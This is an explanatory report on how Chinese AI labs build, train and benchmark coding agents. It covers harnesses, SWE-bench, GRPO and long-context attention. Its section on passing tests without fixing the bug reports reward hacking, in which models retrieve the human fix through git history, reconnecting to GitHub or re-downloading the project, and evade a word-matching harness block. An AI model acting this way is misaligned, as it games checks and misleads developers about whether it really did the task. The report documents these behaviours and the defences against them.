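# Chinese AI labs' progress in coding and long-horizon agentic tasks

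## Coding agents, the Chinese labs that build them, and how they are scored

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Since 2025 several Chinese companies have built models for this work, and most publish their models for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released one of the early ones, Kimi K2, in July 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* described it as able to execute commands, call outside tools, and write and debug code over many steps on its own. Sixteen months later, Moonshot's rivals included two of China's largest internet companies and a food-delivery business, and several of them claimed results close to those of the leading US models.

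### One bug, from report to repair

A user of an open-source library that turns tables into spreadsheets might file an issue (a written bug report) saying that exporting a table with an empty column crashes the program.

The model can only produce text, so it needs software, called a harness, that gives it tools and carries out its requests. The harness sends the model the issue and a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and for running commands. The model first outputs a request to search for the function named in the error message. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then outputs a request to open the file, where it finds that the function sets each column's width from the longest entry, which fails when there are no entries.

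Before changing anything, the model writes a short script that reproduces the crash. Its first edit gives every column the same fixed width. The script no longer crashes, but when the model runs the library's test suite (small programs that check that the code works as intended), an older test fails because columns with long text are now too narrow. The model then restores the calculation and keeps the fixed width only for empty columns. All the tests pass, and the model finishes by submitting a patch, the list of lines it changed.

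A chatbot could have proposed that same first edit in a single answer, but it could not have discovered on its own that the edit broke something else. The user would have had to find the right file, paste it in, try the fix and report the error. In the loop, the harness does this work and each result shapes the next step, so the user is needed only at the start and the end.

The agent's performance therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, distributes its own harness, called DeepSeek Harness. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* that it treats the model, tools, stored sessions and user interface as separate plug-ins that a developer can swap. DeepSeek also trained its V4.1 Flash model specifically on different configurations of this harness. A model trained this way may do worse in another harness, which is one reason two testers can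 get different scores from the same weights.

Every file the agent opens and every error message it receives goes into the conversation, which must fit within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The window is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that Moonshot released later in 2025, had a window of 256,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Several of the 2026 models take in about a million. A large codebase or the accumulated output of a long run can still exceed that, so harnesses also need ways to shorten or store earlier text.

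The spreadsheet repair takes perhaps ten tool calls, while a long-horizon task takes hundreds of dependent steps or hours of skilled human work. Moonshot claimed that K2 Thinking could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports a larger example from Alibaba. The company said it asked its Qwen3.8-Max model to create an agent framework from scratch, and the model repeatedly wrote code, tested it, previewed the result and read the logs until it had a working tool, "oh-my-cli", which is now public on GitHub.

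Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and no mistake is ever repaired, a run of ten steps is free of mistakes about 90% of the time, and a run of 300 steps about 5% of the time. Real agents can do better because a failed test gives them a chance to go back, as it did with the column widths. They get no such chance when a mistake produces no error message, and in a long project they can build hours of later work on it.

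### The labs and their models

Eight developers account for most of the Chinese models in this field.

| Developer | Model line | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Beijing start-up founded in 2023 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | GLM | Beijing start-up |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou lab, known for its R1 model of January 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud company that also designs AI chips |
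| Tencent | Hunyuan, recently shortened to Hy | Games company and owner of the messaging app WeChat |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Shanghai start-up |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Maker of phones and electric cars |
| Meituan | LongCat | Food delivery and other local services |

Several of the eight labs in the table have ties to one another. Alibaba is among the main investors in Moonshot, according to t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, and Tencent was the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round, at about 10 billion yuan. Tencent's agent products WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy run DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, although Tencent has its own models. Not all eight labs want to sell models. Wang Xing, Meituan's chief executive, told investors in August 2026 that the company would not become a "token factory" and would use its models to support its main business, according to 秦 (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*.

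Most of these models have open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. The table below lists the main releases from Kimi K2 to November 2026.

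| Released | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Open |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Open |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | Open at launch |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Xinhua's launch report mentions no release of weights |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Open |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open at launch |
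| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open from 4 November |
| 2 November 2026 | LongCat-2.5 | Open from 9 November |
| 4 November 2026 | Hunyuan 4 (Hy4) | Open from 20 November |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* gives the months for the DeepSeek preview and the two later GLM models, and Inc. Russia gives the day for Kimi K3. Inc. Russia also lists GLM and Kimi among the open-weight models that US companies have begun to use. Outlets differ by a day on a few dates. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro to 23 October and the release of its weights to 4 November, while IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* dates each event a day later, probably because Beijing is hours ahead of the Americas.

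In the autumn of 2026, some Chinese labs began publishing model weights a week or more after launch. DeepSeek (2026) had published the weights of V4.1 Flash on the day it announced the model. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing its weights. Meituan published the weights of LongCat-2.5 a week after launch, according to IT之家's *美团龙猫开源 LongCat-2.5 模型*, and Tencent published those of Hy4 after sixteen days, although it had already released a preview version in August. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* adds that with this release Tencent had opened every version in its recent Hunyuan language series.

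Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, but The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company did not make its flagship, Qwen4-Max, open weight and promised smaller versions instead. Faisal (2026), writing for a minor technology site in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, dates the flagship's launch to 16 November, a Monday, which fits The Straits Times' account. The first of the smaller versions, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared on 4 December, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local deployment. Alibaba had also published a smaller model from the previous generation, Qwen3.8-Flash, on 26 August, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026)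 reports.

A model can be free to download but too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 104 billion parameters. That saves computation, but all the parameters still have to be in memory. IT之家 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes in a standard 16-bit format and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, both far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Companies and cloud providers can run such a model, but a home user would need something like Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses about 3.8 billion parameters per token.

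Meituan released LongCat-2.5 under the MIT licence and Tencent released Hy4 under Apache 2.0, both of which allow commercial use and modification. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre reports that a company must sign a separate agreement if it offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, and that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

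### How a test marks an attempt

Developers announce these models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. Three benchmarks for coding agents recur in the announcements, and all three give the agent a working computer environment and then check its finished work.

SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs like the spreadsheet example. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They looked for past changes in which a developer fixed a reported issue and also added or altered tests. Each task gives the model the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, but hides the tests for the fix. In 2024 OpenAI had professional developers screen the tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, and 500 of the tasks that passed make up the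 Verified set.

When the agent submits its patch, a program applies it to the project and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human developer's fix and passed after it, and they must pass with the agent's patch too. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and must still pass. For the spreadsheet library, the first group would include an export with an empty column, and the second would include the check on column widths that caught the agent's first edit. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, regardless of whether the code is readable. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

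The screeners estimated that about nine in ten of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. A high score on Verified is therefore evidence of skill at short repairs, but little evidence of skill at long-horizon work. Separately, faults have since been found in its tests.

SWE-bench Pro, which the US data company Scale AI published in September 2025, uses the same two groups of tests on harder material. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. Scale AI left out trivial edits, and the human solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average. Its staff also rewrote the issues to spell out what a correct solution must do, so that agents would not fail for missing a detail found only in the tests. To try to keep the answers out of training data, Scale AI drew the public tasks from code under licences that commercial developers tend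 to avoid, kept a second set of tasks private, and bought a third from start-ups whose code had never been public. Developers reporting a SWE-bench Pro score should specify which set they used, but they usually mean the public one.

Terminal-Bench, from researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, covers more than code repair. The agent gets a written instruction and a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, in an isolated computing environment. It may have to compile an old program, configure a server, recover damaged data or train a small model. When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the machine, such as whether the server responds or the recovered file has the right contents. Any method that produces the correct state counts. The maintainers replace tasks between versions, so percentages on version 2.0 are not comparable with those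 on version 4.0, which Moonshot used for K3.1 Pro.

Even on the same version, a percentage depends on the tester's choices, such as the harness, the time limit, how much reasoning the model may do before each action, and whether the figure is the average or the best of several attempts. Some developers also report results on their own benchmarks. Moonshot tests multi-step engineering work with Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon, which it calls its "internal benchmark", according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This benchmark targets long tasks more directly than SWE-bench Verified does, but outsiders cannot check its tasks or scoring.

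## How the labs train models to do software work

Labs can train models on software tasks with the same kind of automatic grading that benchmarks use. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries to fix each bug several times, a program tests each attempt, and the lab adjusts the model's weights to make what it did in the successful attempts more likely. This step comes late in the process because the lab must first build enough tasks, each with a bug, runnable code and tests, and then train the model until some of its attempts succeed.

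*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole training sequence for one model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team set out to see how capable training could make a small model. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token, far fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Tasks that a program can mark

One of Alibaba's two sources of tasks was GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code and developers propose changes as pull requests. Using a method much like SWE-bench's, Alibaba's pipeline collected pull requests that fixed reported issues, removed those that overlapped with benchmarks, and split each of the rest into the buggy code, the fix and the tests. An agent then built a Docker image (a package of files that starts the same environment every time) and wrote a script to check the code in it. Alibaba kept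 the task only if the script reliably distinguished the buggy code from the fixed code.

Some of the agent's scripts passed that check superficially. For example, a script could distinguish the two versions by searching a file for the corrected line, without running any code. Cao and colleagues filtered out such scripts automatically and trained a separate model to build better environments. Another agent removed tasks with ambiguous descriptions or with tests that did not match the issue. That left 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects, a quarter of them in Python.

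Alibaba created the other source of tasks by deliberately breaking working code. It started from five public collections of projects that already had environments and tests. A language model rewrote or altered some functions, and mechanical rules, which produced more than half of the bugs, altered others. Alibaba kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again. The pipeline then generated an issue text for each bug and removed the test files that exposed it, so that an agent could not work backwards from them. This produced 851,898 tasks from 5,019 projects, about 170 per project and nearly all in Python. Together, the two sources contain about 1.66 million tasks, more than 3,000 times as many as SWE-bench Verified.

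Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 covers many kinds of tools, not just coding tools. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, generated about 20,000 more, and simulated the results of many tool calls. Simulated tools are varied and easy to produce, but a simulator can accept a call that the real tool would reject, so Moonshot used real environments for software tasks.

All of Alibaba's tasks are single repairs. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes a way to make longer tasks from the same raw material. Developers often build a feature over several pull requests, each of which corrects or extends an earlier one. The pipeline finds these chains through references in commit messages and review comments, joins up to five requests, and carries the agent's own edits from each stage into the next, so an early mistake persists. The agent's attempts average 116 tool calls. Fine-tuning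 Z.ai's GLM-4.6 on only 239 of them raised its score on Toolathlon, a test of using many different tools, a relative gain of 47%. But GLM-4.6 had also produced the attempts and graded them by comparing its patches with the human ones, so any error it tends to overlook could have stayed in the training data.

### Mid-training on code and on records of agents at work

Mid-training is ordinary next-token prediction on selected material. Cao and colleagues took the pre-trained base of Qwen3-Next, a general model, and trained it on trillions more tokens, mostly natural text and code. About 600 billion tokens were code arranged by project, so that files appeared alongside the files they depend on. They formatted each pull request as a problem, followed by the surrounding code and then the edit.

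Alibaba used Qwen3-Coder-480B, an older and much larger model, to rewrite web pages without their advertisements and broken formatting. Training on the rewritten pages instead of the originals raised the score on EvalPlus, a test of short Python functions, from 54.4 to 63.1, and on MultiPL-E, which covers several programming languages, from 36.0 to 48.4.

The 480-billion-parameter model also generated the records of agents at work. Alibaba ran it on the synthetic tasks in six harnesses, including its own Qwen Code and Anthropic's Claude Code. Alibaba discarded attempts that failed, broke off or contained malformed tool calls, and kept the rest as training text, with every command and its output in order. This is distillation between Alibaba's own models, which is separate from the disputed claim that Chinese labs train on US models' outputs.

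Each of these records lists the harness's tools only once, at the start. Developers usually prepare training text by joining documents end to end and cutting the result at fixed lengths. This would leave many pieces of the records without the list, and the model would practise calling tools whose format it had never seen. Alibaba instead fitted whole records together and split only those that were too long, which gave a stable improvement, especially on long tasks.

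Training on more records from one harness kept improving the model's results in that harness, but improved its results in others much less. Records from OpenHands, a harness built closely around software repair, helped little in the simpler SWE-agent, while records from SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands. Part of the difficulty is that each harness uses its own format for tool calls. In Alibaba's test of format-following, GLM-4.7 produced correct calls every time in one harness's format and never in another's. Alibaba responded by training on 21 formats. With the amount of data held constant, training on more formats raised the SWE-bench Verified score.

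DeepSeek's evidence on the same problem is indirect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports good results for V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own runs of Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas, two tests with a wide range of outside tools. It treats these results as a sign that the model's skill extends beyond DeepSeek's internal harness.

### From one model to specialists and back

After mid-training, Alibaba fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers. To select them, it had an agent play the user and run the code each answer proposed, then dropped answers that did not work. It then trained four specialists from the same starting model.

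Alibaba trained four specialist models and distilled them into one, which a user can run without choosing between specialists. For the web-development specialist, a browser rendered each page and a vision model compared screenshots from before and after a click. Alibaba trained another specialist on the tool formats of different coding applications. It trained a third to answer programming questions in a single reply, with unit tests as the reward. No person had written those tests, so Alibaba generated several candidates and kept the ones that agreed best with independently generated solutions. The software-engineering specialist trained on whole repairs.

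*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes training a single model with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and then on general requests. A model trained this way tends to lose earlier skills as it gains new ones, so the team distilled the earlier stages into the later ones. GLM-5's mid-training also concentrated on long agent records, while Alibaba kept the share of synthetic data as small as it could because it feared producing a narrow model. Moonshot also trained K2 on tasks that a program can't grade, such as writing, by having the model judge its own answers against written criteria and using those judgments as rewards.

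### How a test result changes the model

The reinforcement-learning formula behind much of this work comes from mathematics. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, Tsinghua and Peking University introduced group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method at the time needed a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the formula compares each attempt with the group:

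Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens that the model produced:

min( ρ × Aᵢ , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ )

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability when the model produced it. The clip function holds ρ within a narrow band, so that one batch of attempts cannot move the model far. (Shao and colleagues also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which some coding recipes now leave out.)

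Suppose a model makes four attempts, or rollouts, at the spreadsheet bug:

| Rollout | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the function, repairs it, runs the tests, corrects its first edit | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Opens thirty unrelated files, then makes the same repair | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Finds the function, gives every column a fixed width, submits without running the tests | 0 | −1 |
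| 4 | Edits the wrong file | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so rollouts 1 and 2 have an advantage of +1 and rollouts 3 and 4 have an advantage of −1. Training makes every token the model produced in the first two rollouts more likely and every token it produced in the other two less likely. With ε at 0.2, a token that started with a probability of 0.50 stops contributing to the update once its probability rises to 0.60 in rollout 1 or falls to 0.40 in rollout 3.

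If only rollout 1 had passed, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. For this reason, Cao and colleagues estimated each task's pass rate in advance and removed tasks that were too easy and failures that were mostly noise.

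Labs and researchers have since varied the formula. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, keeps the group comparison but computes ρ over the whole attempt rather than token by token. Training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B this way inside three existing harnesses raised its SWE-bench Verified score in each. In OpenHands, for example, the score rose from 64.0% to 70.4%.

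### One result for a hundred steps

In the table, rollout 2 gets credit for thirty useless file openings, and rollout 3 loses credit for finding the right function. Such errors tend to cancel over many groups, because successful attempts find the function more often than failed ones do. But in longer attempts, more steps share a single reward, so it takes more attempts to distinguish the useful steps. The average attempt by Alibaba's software-engineering specialist grew from 50 turns to 130 during training.

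Alibaba added penalties for attempts that ran past the turn limit and for malformed tool calls, but these don't measure whether a step brought the repair closer. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, its university and Tencent, rewards progress directly. Whenever the agent changes the code, the method repeats the change in a copy of the environment and runs the hidden tests there. It then calculates a score: the share of broken tests now fixed, minus 0.1 if any previously working test now fails, minus half the share of previously working tests that now fail. The reward for a step is the change in this score, multiplied by 0.2.

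In the spreadsheet repair, one test is broken and fifty must keep passing. The first edit stops the crash but breaks the test on column widths, so the score rises from 0 to 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.89 and the step earns a reward of about 0.18. The second edit repairs the widths, which raises the score by the remaining 0.11 and earns about 0.02. Opening a file that the human fix changed also earns a small reward, but only once. Earlier steps receive a share of later rewards, starting at 18% for the step just before and shrinking by a tenth with each step further back. An agent cannot gain reward by breaking something and repairing it, because the loss cancels the gain. Cui and colleagues add these amounts to the ordinary advantage, which still depends on the final result.

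In one comparison, plain GRPO raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.6% to 58.2%, and milestone rewards raised the same model's score to 63.8%. The average attempt also shortened from 113.5 turns to 81.8. Removing only the milestones lowered the score to 59.4%, so they account for most of the gain over plain GRPO. The extra test runs added only about two seconds to an attempt because they ran while the model was generating its next step. The method helps less when a task has only one broken test, since the milestone reward then stays near zero until the repair is almost done.

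Under plain GRPO, milestones don't help with a task the model never solves. If only 5% of attempts succeed, as in the earlier example of a 300-step run, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *SPROUT* by restarting attempts from the middle. They work at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing and Peking universities and King's College London. One also has a post at Amazon, but the work took place outside that role.

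SPROUT saves the machine's disk and the conversation after every turn. When an attempt fails, the same model reads the test feedback, picks an earlier turn, and writes a different next action. This starts a new branch that keeps the work up to that turn. For training, each task gets two attempts from the beginning and three branches from each of those. The model trains on the successful branches without the feedback that guided them, so that it learns to make the correction unprompted.

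| Trained by | Benchmark | Before | Plain GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (milestones) | SWE-bench Verified | 53.6% | 58.2% | 63.8% |
| | SWE-bench Pro, public set | 30.8% | 33.9% | 39.3% |
| Liu and colleagues (branching) | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| | DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

The comparison with plain GRPO overstates the benefit of branching. Plain GRPO left Qwen3.8-27B worse than before training on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that the comparison run was unstable or poorly tuned. Branching raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, by only 3.5 points over its score before training.

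SPROUT can also search for solutions without any training. With Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, it raised the share of tasks solved from 72.3% to 98.2%. The search uses the results of the hidden tests, however, so the higher score doesn't measure what K3 can do alone. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which tests failed and acting on it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, one attempt solved 42.5% of tasks and the full method solved 85.8%, but going back to a saved state without a suggested next action solved only 49.6%. Using the test results is legitimate during training, since the lab already has the tests.

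### Attempts that hold up the rest

Long attempts also vary greatly in duration. Suppose eight machines each run one attempt, and seven finish in ten minutes while the last takes two hours. If training has to wait for all eight, the machines are idle for 80% of their combined time.

For K2, Moonshot paused unfinished attempts and resumed them in the next round. The GLM-5 Team used some processors to generate attempts continuously while others updated the weights. Du and colleagues do the same and start a new attempt as soon as an old one ends. SPROUT saves time because its branches do not repeat the work before the branching point. It cut the average training step from 3.77 hours to 2.28.

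With continuous generation, the weights change while an attempt is still running, so the model learns from actions that an older version of itself chose. In *ARCTIC-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the US data company Snowflake and three US universities, measured the problems this causes by repeatedly training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 160 tasks that it could already sometimes solve. Two public training recipes, one that waited for every attempt to finish and one that did not, climbed to about 70% and then became unstable, especially the second, so a paper that reported only the early part of either run would have shown a success.

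Some of the trouble came from scheduling. At one point a single server had 186 requests in progress while the others had 8, and attempts stuck in that queue were too old to use by the time they finished. Spreading the load cut the number of discarded attempts from 27 per update to fewer than one, and the time per update from 22 minutes to 11.6. The full set of repairs, which also included stricter checks on the model's output and closer agreement between the generation and training software, brought the score on the 160 tasks to about 95% and kept it there.

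### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour nobody wanted. When a model earns a high reward without doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking. Coding environments make this easy because they often contain the answer. Developers track changes with git, a program that stores a project's whole history. A copy of an old version may therefore still contain the later fix, which a model can display with one git command.

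Alibaba removed the links to later versions before training began. As the model improved, it found the fix in other ways, by reconnecting the local copy to GitHub or downloading the project again with general-purpose tools. Alibaba left the network on because agents have good reasons to download packages and documentation. Instead, the harness now blocks any tool call that contains both a link to a code repository and a command that fetches data from the network, and tells the model that the action is forbidden. After reading attempts by hand, Cao and colleagues concluded that the rule had effectively ended the behaviour.

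The rule matches words, though, and an agent can find the answer in ways that use neither. For example, it could install a newer release of the same library, which would include the fix, from a package index. Du and colleagues enforce their limits outside the agent's reach. A separate process with higher privileges controls the network, the project's history stays hidden until the attempt is over, and the packages the tests need are already in the image. They also found environments with the opposite fault, where the reward did not depend on the agent's behaviour.

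With weak tests, a model can also earn a reward for a wrong repair without breaking any rule. Liu and colleagues at Snowflake audited three public collections of training tasks, 21,099 tasks in all. They dropped tasks that would not run or whose tests did not separate the buggy code from the fixed code, which left 17,861. For each of these, a language model tried to write plausible but wrong patches, and the real scoring program graded them. On 5,351 of these tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward. On another 1,233, the tests required something the issue didn't mention, so a sensible repair could fail. The team rewrote those issues and kept 7,500 tasks in all.

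This audit did not cover Alibaba's 1.66 million tasks, and Alibaba's quality-control agent may have caught some of these faults. But the 5,351 faulty tasks had already passed the central test that Alibaba describes, telling buggy code from fixed code. The audit also found that the number of tasks matters less than it seems to, since training on the smaller, checked set improved results on problems outside it.

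### How far a training report can be trusted

Liu and colleagues at Snowflake trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on test results, using a public set of 3,606 tasks and a single machine with eight GPUs, and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. The method therefore also works well outside the labs that promote it. Cui and colleagues have published their code, as have Du and colleagues, so other teams can repeat those experiments too.

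It is hard to tell whether a particular method is responsible for a released model's scores. The GLM-5 Team reports an average improvement of about 20% over GLM-4.7 on eight benchmarks and credits its new attention mechanism and reinforcement-learning system, among other things. But the team also trained the model on more data and made it twice the size of GLM-4.5, at 744 billion parameters. Because these changes were made together, the 20% cannot be divided among them.

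Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-Next allow a somewhat better comparison because they share a pre-trained base. On Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing in several languages, the coding model scored 66.2 and Qwen3-Next scored 52.9. The coding model also did much better on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with 83.1 against 69.6, but slightly worse on FullStackBench, a broad programming test. These differences must come from what Alibaba did after pre-training, but it is unclear how much the 1.66 million tasks, the larger model's records and the four specialists each contributed.

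Comparisons between finished models from different companies reveal even less about training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, reports that its model scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro against 62.1% for GLM-5.2, while larger general models score higher on terminal and scientific coding. Training mainly on code repairs would produce that pattern, but a different base model might too.

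A company doesn't necessarily use a method in its products just because its name is on the paper. Tencent employees helped write *SWE-MILE*, which used milestone rewards to train on 1,952 Python tasks, but that isn't evidence that Tencent trained Hy4 this way.

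## How an agent keeps working for hours

An agent on a long task must get through hundreds of steps without a fatal mistake and keep track of what it did earlier. Labs work on both problems, partly in the model and partly in the harness.

### How errors add up

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting through n steps is then

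(1 − e)ⁿ

An agent with a 15% chance of error at each step has a 4% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. If the error rate falls to 5%, that chance rises to 36%. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, uses this arithmetic to explain why Tencent drew attention to error rates when it launched Hy4. Tencent reported that the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, had fallen from 15.76% in the preview to 5.45%. The hallucination rate doesn't measure errors per step, so the calculation illustrates the effect of fewer errors but doesn't predict how often Hy4 will succeed.

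The formula also gives the length of run that an agent completes half the time, roughly 0.69/e steps. That is about 14 steps at an error rate of 5%, 69 at 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length, so an accuracy gain that would be hard to notice in a chatbot can matter a great deal in an agent.

Real agents do better than this when they repair mistakes, as in the spreadsheet example. An agent that catches and fixes four out of five mistakes has an effective error rate of 1% instead of 5%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Harnesses can help by making more mistakes visible. *openJiuwen* (2026), from Huawei, describes a harness that analyses the code after relevant edits, much as a programmer's editor underlines errors, and adds the most important warnings to the conversation. This catches a call to a function that doesn't exist, but it can't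 catch a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. The harness can also have a separate evaluator judge whether the task is complete, so that the run doesn't end just because the agent reports success. The run still stops if it reaches its limit on time or attempts, whatever the evaluator decides.

Errors are also correlated. An agent that misreads the issue at the start will get most of the later steps wrong, while one that reads it correctly may find them easy. Suppose the error rate is 10% per step on half of all tasks and zero on the other half. The average is still 5%, but the agent now completes 56% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. But its failures are all in the hard half, where a second attempt is likely to fail too.

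Huawei's results show how success falls in practice as tasks get longer. Its harness, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, solved 92% of the tasks that would take an engineer under 15 minutes, 81% of those that would take 15 minutes to an hour, and 52% of the 42 tasks that would take one to four hours. If errors were independent and every ten minutes of work carried an 8% risk of failure, a two-hour task would succeed only 37% of the time. The actual decline looks slower than that, though the time bands are broad.

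### Reading a million tokens

A long run produces a long conversation, and the model has to use it to generate each new token. In ordinary attention, each layer compares the new token with every earlier one to determine which are relevant. The work per token therefore grows with the length of the text, and the total work grows with the square of the length. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons in each layer. The model also stores numbers for each earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text at every step.

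Sparse attention reduces the work by selecting a few earlier tokens for full comparison. DeepSeek developed the version that Z.ai adopted for GLM-5. A small component, the indexer, first gives every earlier position s a quick score:

I(s) = Σₕ wₕ × ReLU(qₕ · k(s))

Here k(s) is a short list of numbers that represents position s, and each qₕ is a similar list calculated from the current token. Their product is large when they match. ReLU replaces negative products with zero, and the weights wₕ set how much each comparison counts. The model then applies full attention only to the positions with the highest scores.

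*LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long contexts, gives the settings for GLM-5.2. The model has 78 layers, and each selects at most 2,048 positions. Only 21 of the layers run the indexer, and the other 57 reuse a selection from a nearby layer. With a million tokens in the context, the work for one new token is as follows:

| Method | Quick scores | Full comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in 78 layers | none | 78,000,000 |
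| Sparse attention, indexer in every layer | 78,000,000 | about 160,000 |
| GLM-5.2, indexer in 21 layers | 21,000,000 | about 160,000 |

Selection cuts the number of full comparisons by a factor of almost 500, leaving the quick scoring as most of the remaining work. Sharing the selections reduces that by a factor of 3.7. According to NVIDIA's model card for GLM-5.2, sharing cuts the model's total computation per token by a factor of 2.9, which is lower because sharing doesn't reduce computation in the rest of the network.

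DeepSeek V4 also compresses the text before reading it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes how V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, does this. In 21 layers, the model selects 512 compressed entries. In another 20, it reads everything, with each block of 128 tokens merged into one entry, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, at a million tokens the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, even though V3.2 already used sparse attention.

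DeepSeek focused on the cache in V4.1 Flash because storing and moving it had become the main obstacle to cheaper long runs. Several layers now share one cache, and the model stores most of it at 4 bits per number. The part that covers the whole context takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model would have needed about 390 gigabytes for the same context. The new model also uses 8 billion parameters per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes. This suits agents because they read far more, in the form of tool output, than they write.

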